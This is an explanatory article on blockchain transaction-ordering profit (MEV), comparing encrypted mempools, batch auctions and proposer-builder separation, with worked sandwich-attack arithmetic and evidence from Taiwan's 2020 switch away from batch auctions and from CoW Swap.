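# Encrypted mempools, batch auctions and proposer-builder separation: do they reduce extraction or relocate it?

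## How transaction order creates profit, and how to tell reduction from relocation

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most that anyone can earn by including, excluding or reordering transactions in a blockchain's block. The term developed around Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, but the problem is older. Whenever trade orders wait to execute, someone who sees them early or controls which goes first can profit at the expense of the people who sent them. Such profit is called extraction.

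Market designers have three main remedies: hide trades until nobody can change their order, clear many trades at a single price, or separate the party that orders trades from the party that approves them. All three now run in live markets, but people disagree about whether they reduce traders' losses or only relocate the profit. Relocation means that traders lose as much as before, but the money goes to someone else or reaches the same people by another route. It is easy to mistake for success because the old form of the profit disappears.

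### Transactions, blocks and the mempool

A blockchain is a shared record of accounts that many computers keep in sync without a central operator. A user changes the record by sending a transaction, a cryptographically signed instruction such as to pay Bob 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) or to run a program with certain inputs. According to *Transactions*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, the instruction goes out to the whole network and joins a pool of other pending transactions. This pool is the mempool. The transaction takes effect only when a validator, an operator who has deposited 32 ETH to help run the network, includes it in a block. Until then, anyone connected to the network can read what the user is about to do.

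A block is an ordered batch of transactions. Ethereum adds one every twelve seconds, and the protocol randomly selects one validator, called the proposer, to propose each block. An example in *Blocks*, from the same documentation, shows why the order matters. Bob has 0.5 ETH. Alice sends him 1 ETH, and Bob then sends 1.2 ETH to a program. The network applies transactions one at a time, each starting from the balances the last one left, so Bob can cover his payment only because Alice's came first.

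The protocol doesn't define a correct order for transactions. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of MEV research, points out that whoever produces the block can choose which transactions to include and in what order. Block producers usually favour the transactions that pay them most.

### A sandwich attack, worked through

Order matters most for trades, because of how exchanges on blockchains set prices. An automated market maker (AMM) is a program that holds reserves of two assets and trades with anyone at a price it computes from those reserves. The people who deposit the reserves are its liquidity providers, and they share the fees that traders pay. Many AMMs follow the constant-product rule:

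x · y = k

Here x and y are the two reserves, and k is a number that every trade must leave unchanged. Someone who pays in d of the second asset therefore receives x − k/(y + d) of the first. Each purchase of an asset leaves less of it in the pool, so the next buyer pays more.

Take a pool of 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. The product k is 30 million, and a very small purchase costs 3,000 USDC per ETH. A user wants to spend 30,000 USDC on ETH. An attacker sees the order in the mempool, buys first, lets the user's purchase push the price up further, and then sells. Ignoring fees, the pool goes through these states:

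| Step | Pays in | Receives | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No attack* | | | |
| User buys | 30,000 USDC | 9.09 ETH | 90.91 ETH, 330,000 USDC |
| *With the attack* | | | |
| Attacker buys | 15,000 USDC | 4.76 ETH | 95.24 ETH, 315,000 USDC |
| User buys | 30,000 USDC | 8.28 ETH | 86.96 ETH, 345,000 USDC |
| Attacker sells | 4.76 ETH | 17,912 USDC | 91.72 ETH, 327,088 USDC |

The user pays an average of 3,622 USDC per ETH instead of 3,300 and so receives 0.81 ETH less. The attacker profits by 2,912 USDC.

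If ETH trades at 3,000 USDC everywhere else, the user's missing 0.81 ETH is worth 2,428 USDC, which is 484 less than the attacker made. The other 484 USDC comes from an arbitrageur's profit. Without an attack, the user's purchase raises the pool's price to 3,630 USDC, and an arbitrageur can then make 2,727 USDC by selling ETH into the pool until the price returns to 3,000. After the sandwich, the arbitrageur can make only 2,243 USDC. So most of the attacker's profit is a new loss to the user, and the rest is money that another bot would have collected anyway.

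The user's main defence is a slippage limit, the smallest amount the user will accept. If the trade would return less, it is cancelled. A limit of 9 ETH, 1 percent below the expected 9.09, would hold the attacker's first purchase to about 1,583 USDC and the profit to about 330 USDC. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that, for small trades, the attacker's best first purchase is half the size of the victim's, the proportion in the table. Exact arithmetic on a pool without fees does not support this rule. Doubling the first purchase to 30,000 USDC raises the profit to 5,410 USDC, and the victim's slippage limit is what actually constrains the attacker.

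A trader who sets a loose limit can lose most of a trade to a sandwich attack. Gogol and colleagues describe one who tried in March 2025 to swap 220,000 USDC for USDT, another dollar token, and got back about 5,000 USDT. Most attacks take far less, but they are frequent. About a third of Ethereum's blocks contain at least one sandwich attack, or roughly one victim every 30 seconds, according to a public dashboard that Benedikt and Julian cite in *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools*.

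### Who loses in each kind of extraction

Sandwiches are only one source of MEV. Mancino and Sevim describe the common strategies as built from front-running (trading just before someone else's transaction) and back-running (trading just after it). For judging a redesign, sorting the strategies by who loses is more useful than sorting them by these moves.

| Type | What the extractor does | Who loses |
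|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack | Buys before a victim's purchase and sells after it | The victim, who gets a worse price |
| Back-running arbitrage | Trades after a large swap has pushed a pool's price away from other markets | The trader who moved the price, though the back-runner did not cause that loss |
| Liquidation | Repays a loan whose collateral has become too small, and collects a fee | The borrower, who owes the fee whoever collects it |
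| CEX-DEX arbitrage | Trades against a pool whose price lags behind a centralized exchange | The pool's liquidity providers |

Back-running is harder to classify because it doesn't cause the user's loss. In the worked example, the user overpays 2,727 USDC by making a large purchase in a small pool, whether or not anyone back-runs the trade. A back-runner collects that money. An order-flow auction makes searchers (traders who look for such opportunities, usually with programs) bid for the right to back-run a user, and gives the user part of the bid. The user can therefore end up better off than in a market with no extraction.

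Some of this activity is also useful. The Ethereum project's explainer, *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, credits arbitrage between exchanges with keeping prices right, and quick liquidations with making sure lenders get repaid. In its example of arbitrage, a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH in a single transaction by buying on one exchange and selling on another. A redesign that eliminated all MEV would stop those services along with sandwich attacks, which is one reason total MEV is a poor measure of harm.

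### Stale prices and loss-versus-rebalancing

In CEX-DEX arbitrage, the losers are liquidity providers, who never sent a transaction. Most trading in large cryptocurrencies takes place on centralized exchanges, where prices move continuously, while an AMM's price moves only when somebody trades with it. If ETH jumps from 3,000 to 3,300 USDC on the outside market, the price in a pool of 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC is still 3,000. An arbitrageur can buy 4.65 ETH from the pool at an average of 3,146, sell it outside at 3,300, and make 715 USDC at the expense of the liquidity providers, whose ETH was sold at a stale price.

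Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, gave this cost its standard definition. They compare the pool with an imaginary portfolio that makes exactly the same purchases and sales of the risky asset, at the outside market price instead of the pool's. The shortfall of the pool against that portfolio is loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR). When the outside price moves from P to P + dP, the pool sells a quantity dx at an average of P + dP/2, halfway along the move, and so gives up dx · dP/2. Adding up these slivers over time yields a simple formula for a constant-product pool:

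LVR per unit of time = (σ²/8) × value of the pool

where σ is the volatility of the price. At a volatility of 5 percent a day, the pool loses about 0.03 percent of its value daily, or some 11 percent over a year at that pace.

Trading fees may or may not cover this loss. For one large pool of ETH and USDC on Uniswap, an exchange built from AMMs, Milionis and colleagues found that fees exceeded LVR by about 8 percent a year between August 2021 and July 2022. They also found that 99.991 percent of the variation in the pool's raw gains and losses came from the price of ETH. Any test of whether a redesign has helped liquidity providers has to remove that price movement first, because it would otherwise hide the redesign's effect.

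LVR arises without anyone reading a pending order, because the arbitrageur needs only the public price on another exchange and a place near the front of the next block. Hiding users' transactions therefore does nothing to prevent it. Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach observe in *On the limits of encrypted mempools* that whoever orders the block can gain by adding their own trade at the last moment and leaving out rival trades, encrypted or not. Mancino and Sevim cite a measurement of $233.8 million from CEX-DEX arbitrage between August 2023 and March 2025.

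### The bidding wars of 2019 and the three responses

In August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, an algorithmic trader writing as pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners could place their own transactions before and after a victim's trade. Miners produced Ethereum's blocks until validators replaced them in 2022.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) supplied the evidence and coined the term MEV, in which the M originally stood for "miner". They ran modified Ethereum software in several data centres for nine months to record bids that never reach a block and so leave no trace on the chain. To keep the measurement clean, they counted only transactions that combined several trades and made a net gain in every asset. Bots had earned at least 6 million dollars from these transactions alone.

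The recordings showed bots competing for the same opportunities by raising their fees. In one contest from November 2018, somebody had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently by misplacing a digit. Two bots spotted the mistake. The opening bid was 25 gwei per unit of computation (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), and within five seconds the eventual winner was bidding 134. The winner paid a fee of about $5 for a trade that brought in about $267. The loser's transaction also went into the block but failed, and the loser still paid for the attempted computation. Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions, after gas, the unit of computation.

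"Flash Boys 2.0" identified two kinds of damage beyond the trades themselves. Bidding wars filled blocks and raised fees for people who had no part in them. And if a past block held enough profit, a miner might earn more by rewriting the chain from that block to take the profit than by extending the chain, which would undermine the record that everybody relies on. The paper called this a time-bandit attack and calculated that the profits then available were already enough to pay for one.

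Three ingredients made all this possible. Orders were readable before they executed, trades executed one after another at different prices, and the right to choose the sequence went to the highest bidder in a chaotic public scramble. Each redesign goes after one of the three:

- An encrypted mempool keeps transactions unreadable until a block has fixed their order, so that nobody can trade on their contents beforehand.
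- A batch auction collects orders over an interval and clears them together at one price, so that arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.
- Proposer-builder separation (PBS) has specialists called builders bid for the right to fill a block, while the proposer merely picks a bid.

Batch auctions began as a response to speed races on stock exchanges, where fast traders hit stale quotes. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, interprets MEV as an institutionalized version of the front-running that batch auctions were supposed to remove: a block is already a batch, but one party controls the order of transactions inside it.

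PBS has a more modest aim than the other two. Builders can still read orders, and the right to sequence them remains valuable. Its supporters want to take extraction out of validators' hands, so that small validators can earn as much from it as large ones and nobody has a reason to rewrite old blocks. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* bases its case for PBS on those goals, not on lower losses for traders, so PBS can achieve them even if traders lose as much as before.

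### Four questions to ask of any redesign

Claims that a redesign "reduces MEV" tend to run several things together. Four questions pull them apart:

1. What do traders and liquidity providers lose?
2. Who collects it?
3. What does the contest for it waste?
4. Which new party do users have to trust?

A design reduces extraction only if it lowers the losses of traders and liquidity providers. A trader's loss is the difference between what the trade returned and what it would have returned if nobody had exploited it, and a liquidity provider's loss is LVR minus fees. Showing a reduction also requires a comparison, since sandwiches may become rarer because people trade less or have moved to another exchange where sandwiches aren't counted.

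The money a searcher extracts from a user can pass to a builder, then to a proposer, and sometimes back to the user as a rebate. A rebate reduces the user's loss. The other transfers leave the loss unchanged, but who keeps the money can still matter a good deal for which validators prosper and how concentrated the network becomes.

Waste is what the contest uses up without paying anyone, such as the block space taken by failed transactions and the money firms spend to be a few microseconds faster than each other. A fee to a validator is a transfer, not waste. A redesign that ended the contest but left traders' losses unchanged would still be an improvement, though not the one they usually hear about.

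Trust comes last because the harm from misplaced trust may not show up in any data. An encrypted mempool usually depends on a committee whose members each hold a share of the decryption key. Garimidi and colleagues compare this committee with the validators who secure the chain, whose tampering is public. Committee members can pool their shares early and read the transactions in private without leaving evidence, so nobody can punish them. Other protections also depend on trusted parties. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the trusted party for each protection it covers. These include builders, auction operators, searchers and the single company that orders transactions on some networks, and any of them could use that position to extract profit.

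### What the usual statistics measure

Public arguments about MEV mostly rely on the number of attacks, the attackers' gross profit, and payments to validators, none of which measures how much traders lose.

Attack counts depend heavily on how researchers define an attack. Gogol and colleagues searched five rollups (cheaper networks that settle their records on Ethereum) for the sandwich pattern, in which one party trades before and after somebody else in the same pool and block. More than 95 percent of the matches failed basic economic checks, and the median match lost money. Most were ordinary trades that happened to fall in that order. Heimbach and colleagues guard against this by keeping only bots that made at least 100 apparent sandwiches, profited from at least 60 percent of them, and devoted at least a quarter of their activity to sandwich trades.

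Even a careful count of attacks measures only how often they happen. Heimbach and colleagues studied sandwich attacks on transactions that were supposed to be safe from them, and counted 30,607 on Ethereum and 1,889 on a rollup named Base over three years. Base had about 6 percent as many attacks as Ethereum, but they made only half of 1 percent as much gross profit ($3,031 against $622,358). A count of zero doesn't guarantee safety either. The researchers found no such attacks on Arbitrum, whose design closely resembles that of Base, and they caution that counts reflect what attackers do today and are little guide to what they could do.

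Gross profit is what attackers take before costs. It comes closer to the traders' loss but doesn't match it, and in the worked example it overstates the user's loss by a fifth. Net profit measures how attractive the attacks are as a business. Fees consumed 59 percent of gross profit in the Ethereum attacks that Heimbach and colleagues measured, and 10 percent on Solana, a rival blockchain. Ethereum's attackers kept a much smaller share, but none of the difference went to their victims. All these figures measure what attackers actually took, whereas MEV in the strict sense is the maximum they could have taken with perfect ordering, which nobody observes directly.

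Payments to validators show how the proceeds are divided. In the trades that Daian and colleagues recorded, the winning bot typically kept about 65 percent of the revenue. The explainer *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* notes that searchers in the most competitive kinds of arbitrage may now pay 90 percent or more to the validator. Rising payments can therefore mean more extraction or stronger competition for the same amount. If the attacker in the worked example paid the validator 90 percent of the profit, the validator would receive 2,621 USDC and the attacker would keep 291, but the user would still be 0.81 ETH short.

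## The Taiwan Stock Exchange's batch auctions and their end in 2020

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large stock market that matched buyers and sellers mainly by batch auction. It then switched all its stocks to continuous trading on the same day. Economists have mostly proposed the opposite change, but the switch is the best evidence available on how batching affects traders' losses, because the exchange and its stocks stayed the same while the trading rule changed.

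### Stale quotes in a continuous market

Almost all stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book. Traders post orders to buy or sell at a stated price, and a computer processes each message as it arrives. Market makers are firms that post both buy and sell prices and earn the spread, which is the gap between the two. Like liquidity providers in an AMM, they lose money when someone trades against a price that has gone out of date.

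Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that the continuous design itself causes this loss, however fast market makers become. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, set out the reasoning with N firms that see the same news at the same moment and react equally fast. One of them has a quote in the market that the news has made stale, and it tries to cancel. The other N − 1 try to trade against the quote first, which traders call sniping. The computer takes one message at a time, so chance decides whose comes first, and a sniper beats the market maker with probability

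(N − 1)/N

With two firms that is one half, and with ten it is 90 percent. Market makers cover the expected loss by widening their spreads, so investors who took no part in the race pay for it. Each firm can also gain by becoming slightly faster than the others, which then have to speed up too. Aldridge describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm pays for speed and competition eliminates the profit.

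### What an interval changes

Budish and his co-authors proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps one every tenth of a second. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at NT$100.00 (New Taiwan dollars) and news raises their value to NT$100.20. In a continuous market, the fastest sniper buys them at the old price and gains NT$20. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, several snipers compete for the 100 shares, and one who bids NT$100.00 loses to one who bids NT$100.10. Their bids push the clearing price towards NT$100.20, so the market maker keeps most of the NT$20.

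Speed still helps when news breaks just before an interval closes, because only the faster trader may get an order in. *Libra* (2019), a proposal for a fairer matching system, works out how often this happens. If one trader is slower than another by dτ and the interval lasts L, both orders land in the same batch with probability

(L − dτ)/L

and each trader then has an even chance of getting the trade. A trader who is one millisecond behind wins 25 percent of the time if the interval is two milliseconds, and 33 percent if it is three. By the same formula the figure is 49.5 percent at 100 milliseconds and 49.99 percent at Taiwan's five seconds.

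Between two trading firms, then, a five-second interval reduces the advantage of speed hardly more than a 100-millisecond one does, but it protects human investors. An investor who reacts a full second late would still win 40 percent of the time with five-second batches, but never with 100-millisecond batches.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but omit the losers, whose messages failed. Daian and colleagues had the same problem on Ethereum, so they recorded losing bids themselves. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed orders. According to Aldridge, they found that races were frequent and lasted microseconds.

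Indriawan and colleagues cite two of their measurements. Latency arbitrage, which means profiting from such races, made up 22 percent of trading volume in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest companies. It also caused 33 percent of the total cost of adverse selection, which is the loss traders take when they post a price and someone better or faster informed trades against it. The other two thirds came from elsewhere, such as from investors who knew more about a company, and batching is not designed to prevent those losses.

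### Taiwan's auctions, from two minutes to five seconds

Taiwan adopted batch auctions in 1985, when computer-assisted matching replaced manual matching, long before anyone suggested them as a way to stop speed races. The exchange shortened the interval between batches from two minutes in the early 1990s to 25 seconds by 2005, 20 seconds in 2010 and five seconds on 29 December 2014 (Tseng 2024, *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume*).

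Each auction used the price at which the most shares could trade. In an example from Indriawan and colleagues, buyers want 20 shares at NT$10.00 and another 50 at NT$9.99, while sellers offer 50 at NT$10.00 and another 50 at NT$10.01, so 20 shares trade at NT$10.00. The exchange then published the volume and the five best unfilled prices on each side, and carried the unfilled orders into the next auction.

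Taiwan ranked orders at the same price by time of arrival, whereas the theorists had proposed sharing out trades at the clearing price in proportion to order size. Tseng found that institutional investors sent most of their new orders in the first second of a batch, apparently to get a good place in the queue. About half of the instructions they sent in that second were cancellations. Individual investors' orders arrived fairly evenly across the interval. Traders in Taiwan therefore still raced each other, but for a place in the queue rather than to trade against stale quotes.

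### The hundred largest stocks after the switch

Continuous trading began on 23 March 2020, while the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide. To separate their effects, Indriawan and colleagues paired each of Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with a Korean stock of similar size, trading volume and volatility, and measured how much more the Taiwanese stocks changed than the Korean ones. Their main comparison is between November 2019 to January 2020 and May to July 2020. It leaves out the turbulent months in between, but including them made little difference to the results.

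An auction market has no standing quotes, so the researchers used the best unfilled prices after each auction. In the example above these are NT$9.99 and NT$10.00, with a midpoint of NT$9.995. They could then split the cost of trading into parts:

- The effective spread is twice the distance between the trade price and the midpoint. It approximates what an investor pays to buy and later sell.
- The price impact is twice the distance the midpoint moves in the trade's direction over the next 15 seconds. It stands for the market maker's loss to adverse selection.
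- The realized spread is the effective spread minus the price impact. It has to cover the market maker's other costs and any profit.

The table gives their averages in basis points (hundredths of a percent of the share price). The last column is the change they attribute to the switch after comparing Taiwan with Korea.

| Measure | Batch auctions | Continuous trading | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
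| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.38 | 23.50 | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | 23.05 | 24.48 | +13.3% |

The increase in adverse selection is the firmest result. The estimate is about 14 times its standard error, and it agrees with the theory. It is also close to the London figure. Adverse selection rose 36 percent, so the increase makes up about 27 percent of adverse selection under continuous trading, compared with 33 percent in London.

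The evidence that trading costs rose is weaker. The estimated increase is only about twice its standard error, and it doesn't match the changes in its components. Price impact rose 36.4 percent, or 1.7 basis points, and the realized spread fell 10.9 percent, or 1.9 basis points, so the effective spread, which is their sum, should have fallen slightly. Estimated separately, it rose by 1.1 basis points. The likely cause is that the researchers rescaled each measure stock by stock before estimating, so the results don't convert cleanly back into averages. Even at face value, the increase would add only about NT$114 to the cost of buying and selling NT$1 million of shares, while Taiwan's tax on the sale alone is NT$3,000.

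The raw averages do add up, though they include any effect of the pandemic. Price impact rose by 3.8 basis points, which equals the 1.1 more that investors paid plus the 2.7 fall in the realized spread. If the realized spread fell because market makers lost profit, they bore most of the cost of the extra sniping. But it may also have fallen because continuous trading made market making cheaper, since a firm could resell its shares at once instead of waiting for the next auction. Indriawan and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

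Trading volume rose by 5.8 percent relative to Korea and volatility by 5.4 percent, but prices became little more accurate. Of four measures of price efficiency, which test whether past price movements predict later ones and how quickly a stock's price reflects news about the whole market, one improved and three showed no significant change.

They also split the sample by trading volume. In the busiest third, price impact rose by 39 percent and trading costs increased. In the least traded third, price impact rose by 33 percent, but lower realized spreads offset this, so trading costs stayed the same. The middle third's listed estimates are identical to the full sample's, which looks like a copying error, so only the other two groups are informative.

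### Evidence in favour of continuous trading

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Citadel Securities is a market maker, as the trade magazine The TRADE notes in its report on the study, so it has a commercial stake in continuous trading. The study compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong to estimate what would have happened without the switch.

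Its best evidence concerns depth, the number of shares available near the current price. The average number on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Depth increased four- to fivefold among the 30 most traded stocks, while in Hong Kong it barely changed. This is compatible with Indriawan and colleagues' finding that slightly fewer shares were available at the single best price, because a market maker who fears snipers has reason to offer fewer shares there and more at worse prices.

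The study's claim that investors saved between NT$550 million and NT$1.36 billion a year has much weaker support. For the lower figure, Citadel Securities treated a fall in two-minute volatility, from 0.0147 to 0.0139 percent, as a fall in the spread and multiplied it by a year's trading. Volatility can fall for reasons unrelated to spreads, and the "before" year ended in the market crash of March 2020. The study's headline increase of 15 percent in volume is also too high, because Citadel Securities subtracted Hong Kong's 80 percent growth in trading from Taiwan's 95 percent. As a ratio, Taiwan's extra growth was about 8 percent. Citadel Securities did not estimate adverse selection or examine which traders gained.

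Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) examined who gained from the switch. According to Aldridge's summary, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, and their shares earned unusually high returns. Price efficiency hardly changed for large companies. But fast traders received a disproportionate share of the benefits, and individuals who traded the shares of smaller companies lost more than they had under the auctions.

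Average trading costs can fall while one group of traders loses more, because the spread measures only the cost of trading immediately. Individuals often leave orders waiting at a fixed price, which exposes them to sniping just as it does market makers. Tseng's figures from 2013 to 2015 suggest that individuals are easy targets, since cancellations made up about 17 percent of their instructions, against 35 percent for institutions. Five-second batches gave slow investors some chance to withdraw an order after bad news, and continuous trading removed most of that chance. This may explain the larger losses, though Aldridge's summary doesn't give the cause.

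### Sources of the disagreement

The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different companies. Indriawan and colleagues studied only the largest stocks, and even there costs did not rise in the least traded third. If quiet stocks have fewer races and waiting for a trading partner is a bigger problem in them, we would expect the improvement that Lee, Riccò and Wang found among smaller companies. The results from Citadel Securities don't fit this pattern, since depth improved most in the busiest stocks. But depth is different from spreads, and it benefits large orders more than small ones.

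The results also depend on the comparison market, because anything that affected only Korea or only Hong Kong in 2020 shows up in these studies as an effect of Taiwan's switch. Volatility rose by 5.4 percent relative to Korea and fell by 18 percent relative to Hong Kong. The two studies measured volatility differently, one by the daily price range and the other by two-minute movements, but that may not explain the whole gap.

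The pandemic's effect is harder to separate from the effect of the switch. Trading boomed in both Taiwan and Hong Kong, and busy markets tend to be deeper and cheaper to trade in whatever their rules. Indriawan and colleagues adjusted for volume, volatility and trade size, which helps account for the boom. But they also found that the switch changed all three, so the adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

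When the exchange changed the timing of trades, it also added several new order types. Before that, it had accepted only limit orders, which state a worst acceptable price. Every stock switched on the same day, so no Taiwanese stock remained under the old rules for comparison. There is good evidence that ending the auctions made adverse selection worse in large stocks, but whether investors as a whole paid more is still unsettled.

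### The cost of waiting for the next auction

A drawback of batching is that no trade can happen, and no new price can form, between auctions. An investor in a hurry waits half an interval on average, which was 2.5 seconds in Taiwan. Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) models exchanges as queues and finds that forced waiting and uncertainty about execution make batch auctions worse for traders overall. In the main simulation, traders' total benefit was 52 percent higher on an ordinary public exchange than in a batch auction, though that figure depends on how much the simulated traders mind waiting.

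Aldridge's survey cites work by Du and Zhu, who found that auctions should run about as often as news arrives when news is scheduled, and far more often than that when it arrives at random, as most market-moving news does. Very short intervals leave some room for sniping, however, so the best length lies somewhere in between.

Taiwan's history is consistent with this. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that cutting the interval from 25 seconds to five improved market quality overall. The later switch from five-second auctions to continuous trading made adverse selection worse. The exchange never tried an auction interval shorter than five seconds, so its history doesn't directly test the tenth-of-a-second auctions the theorists had in mind.

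Other researchers have studied shorter intervals using data from continuous markets. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, fed a continuous market's orders through one-second auctions and got nearly the same trades and prices. One-minute auctions made price crashes significantly less severe. The method assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under different rules. Tseng's evidence on the rush into the first second makes that doubtful. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites a study that estimated the best auction length from data on Euronext, a European exchange group, and concluded that auctions often outperform continuous order books.

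### Europe's periodic auctions

In Europe, very short auctions run alongside continuous markets instead of replacing them. An incoming order or a possible match triggers each auction, which typically lasts about 100 milliseconds. These auctions grew after the EU's 2018 trading rules capped dark trading, in which orders stay hidden until they execute. *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, reports that their share of trading on EU venues rose from 0.5 percent in January 2018 to 2.4 percent in August. By then regulators had suspended dark trading in many stocks. The share later settled at around 1.7 percent.

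ESMA doubted that these auctions were setting prices at all. Some firms that responded to ESMA reported that 99.9 percent of orders were pegged, meaning their prices automatically followed quotes on other markets, and that 80 percent of orders traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices elsewhere. ESMA did not measure these figures itself, but the auctions' rules also support its doubt. All the auctions kept the clearing price within the range of outside quotes, which left it almost no room to move for actively traded stocks.

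Investors may still benefit. Many respondents said the auctions limited the influence of high-speed traders. But the auctions take their prices from continuous markets, where somebody still has to post quotes and risk being sniped. The auctions therefore cannot show what would happen if a whole market cleared in batches, as Taiwan's did.

Research on their effects is divided. Two studies rely on a period when the auctions grew because regulators were restricting another kind of trading, so the effects of the auctions and the restrictions are hard to separate. Zhang and Ibikunle, in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, associate the auctions' growth with lower liquidity and less efficient prices. A preprint, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, attributes the loss of liquidity to the restrictions. It finds that the auctions reduced this loss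 and links them to lower adverse selection.

The auctions have kept growing. The trading firm Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) puts them at 13 percent of European share trading in April 2026, against 52 percent for continuous trading on public order books. Virtu may calculate this share from a different total than ESMA does. ESMA (2026) also found that continuous trading on public order books lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to these auctions. ESMA is now asking again whether the auctions contribute to price formation, according to Linklaters' *ESMA launches call for evidence on the structure of European equity markets*.

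### What exchanges earn from volume

No major exchange had adopted frequent batch auctions as its main system when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the proposal. Indriawan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. Exchanges earn fees on trading volume, and every successful snipe adds to that volume. Total volume in Taiwan rose after the switch, even if higher costs drove some ordinary investors away from the largest stocks. An exchange that adopted batch auctions would risk losing fee income, while much of the benefit would go to investors and market makers.

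When Indriawan and colleagues wrote in 2021, Cboe Global Markets was the only exchange operator permitted to run batch auctions in the United States. It planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading.

Tseng notes that Taiwan's government and brokers, like the exchange, earn more when trading increases, and that regulators treat turnover as a measure of their own performance. Cutting the auction interval from 20 seconds to 15 in 2013 had already raised the value of trading in the most popular stocks by 10.57 percent. The later cut from ten seconds to five brought no further increase, but institutions' share of trading grew.

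Taiwan has kept batch auctions only for fractional lots, which are too small for the main market. These orders still wait up to five seconds for a match. Taiwan News reports a proposal to cut the wait to one second.

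## CoW Swap: batch auctions on Ethereum

CoW Swap is an exchange on Ethereum that, like the old Taiwanese market, collects orders and settles them in batches. Outside firms called solvers match the orders, competing to find traders the best price. CoW stands for "coincidence of wants", which is when one user wants to buy exactly what another wants to sell. Such cases are rare, so users' protection comes mostly from the competition among solvers.

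### From a signed order to a settlement

A user of CoW Swap signs an intent instead of sending a transaction. The intent states the token to sell, the token to buy, the amount and a limit price, but not how to execute the trade. For an ordinary market order, the limit price comes from a current quote and the user's slippage tolerance, according to *What is solving?* in the documentation for CoW Protocol, the system behind CoW Swap. The intent goes to CoW's servers instead of Ethereum's mempool, but everyone in the market can still see the intents waiting for a batch, as Canidio and Fritsch (2023) note in *Arbitrageurs’ profits, LVR, and sandwich attacks*.

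CoW's servers then put the waiting orders up for auction. A solver can fill them by trading with AMMs, selling from its own stock of tokens or matching users with each other. It can bid on single orders and submit batched bids, which cover several orders together. The servers discard any batched bid that would give one of its orders less than a single-order bid offers, and choose the combination of remaining bids with the highest total score. Until May 2025, one solver won the whole batch. *CIP-67* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) proposed the present system, which can have several winners, in order to settle more orders and treat each trader more fairly.

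The score measures how far a bid beats the users' limits. For an order that sells a fixed amount, it is

score = (tokens received − minimum the user would accept + protocol fee) × price of the token

where the price converts everything into a common currency. Suppose the buyer from the background section wants to spend 30,000 USDC and will accept no less than 9 ETH. Ignoring the fee, a bid of 9.09 ETH scores 0.09 ETH and a bid of 9.55 ETH scores 0.55.

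The winning solver then has to carry out the trades on Ethereum before a deadline. Different parties enforce the rules it must follow:

| Rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|
| No user gets less than the limit price allows | A program on the blockchain, automatically |
| The highest-scoring bids win | CoW's servers |
| Users get at least the price that a list of well-known AMMs would have given | CoW DAO, the organization that governs the exchange, after the event |
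| Solvers don't deliberately shift gains between orders that share a token | CoW DAO, after the event |

CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* shows that code enforces only the limit price. Getting a better price depends on CoW running the auction honestly and penalizing solvers who cheat.

### The example pool with a batch

Take the same pool of 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC and the same buyer with 30,000 USDC, and add a second user who wants to sell 5 ETH. In a batch, the seller's 5 ETH goes to the buyer and the pool supplies the rest. If everyone trades at a price p, the buyer receives 30,000/p ETH, so the pool has to supply

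n = 30,000/p − 5

A constant-product pool charges 300,000/(100 − n) USDC per ETH for that amount. Setting this price equal to p gives 105p = 330,000, so p is about 3,143 USDC. The table compares the batch with the same two trades executed one after the other.

| Execution | Buyer receives | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer first | 9.09 ETH | 17,204 USDC |
| Seller first | 9.98 ETH | 14,286 USDC |
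| One batch | 9.55 ETH | 15,714 USDC |

In an ordinary block, whoever orders the transactions can change the amount the buyer receives by 0.89 ETH. The batch removes that choice and leaves less for arbitrageurs. If ETH costs 3,000 USDC elsewhere, the buyer in the batch overpays by about 1,360 USDC, of which 710 goes to the seller and 650 to an arbitrageur who brings the pool's price back into line. When the buyer traded alone, they overpaid by 2,727 USDC, and an arbitrageur could collect all of it.

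CoW's current rule guarantees the same price, before fees, only to users who trade the same two tokens in the same direction. The buyer and seller here trade in opposite directions, so the rule would let a solver give the buyer 9.38 ETH and the seller 16,275 USDC. That bid would also pass the fairness filter if competing bids offered each user only what they could get alone in the pool. The ban on shifting gains between orders might stop it, but only if CoW DAO noticed and chose to act.

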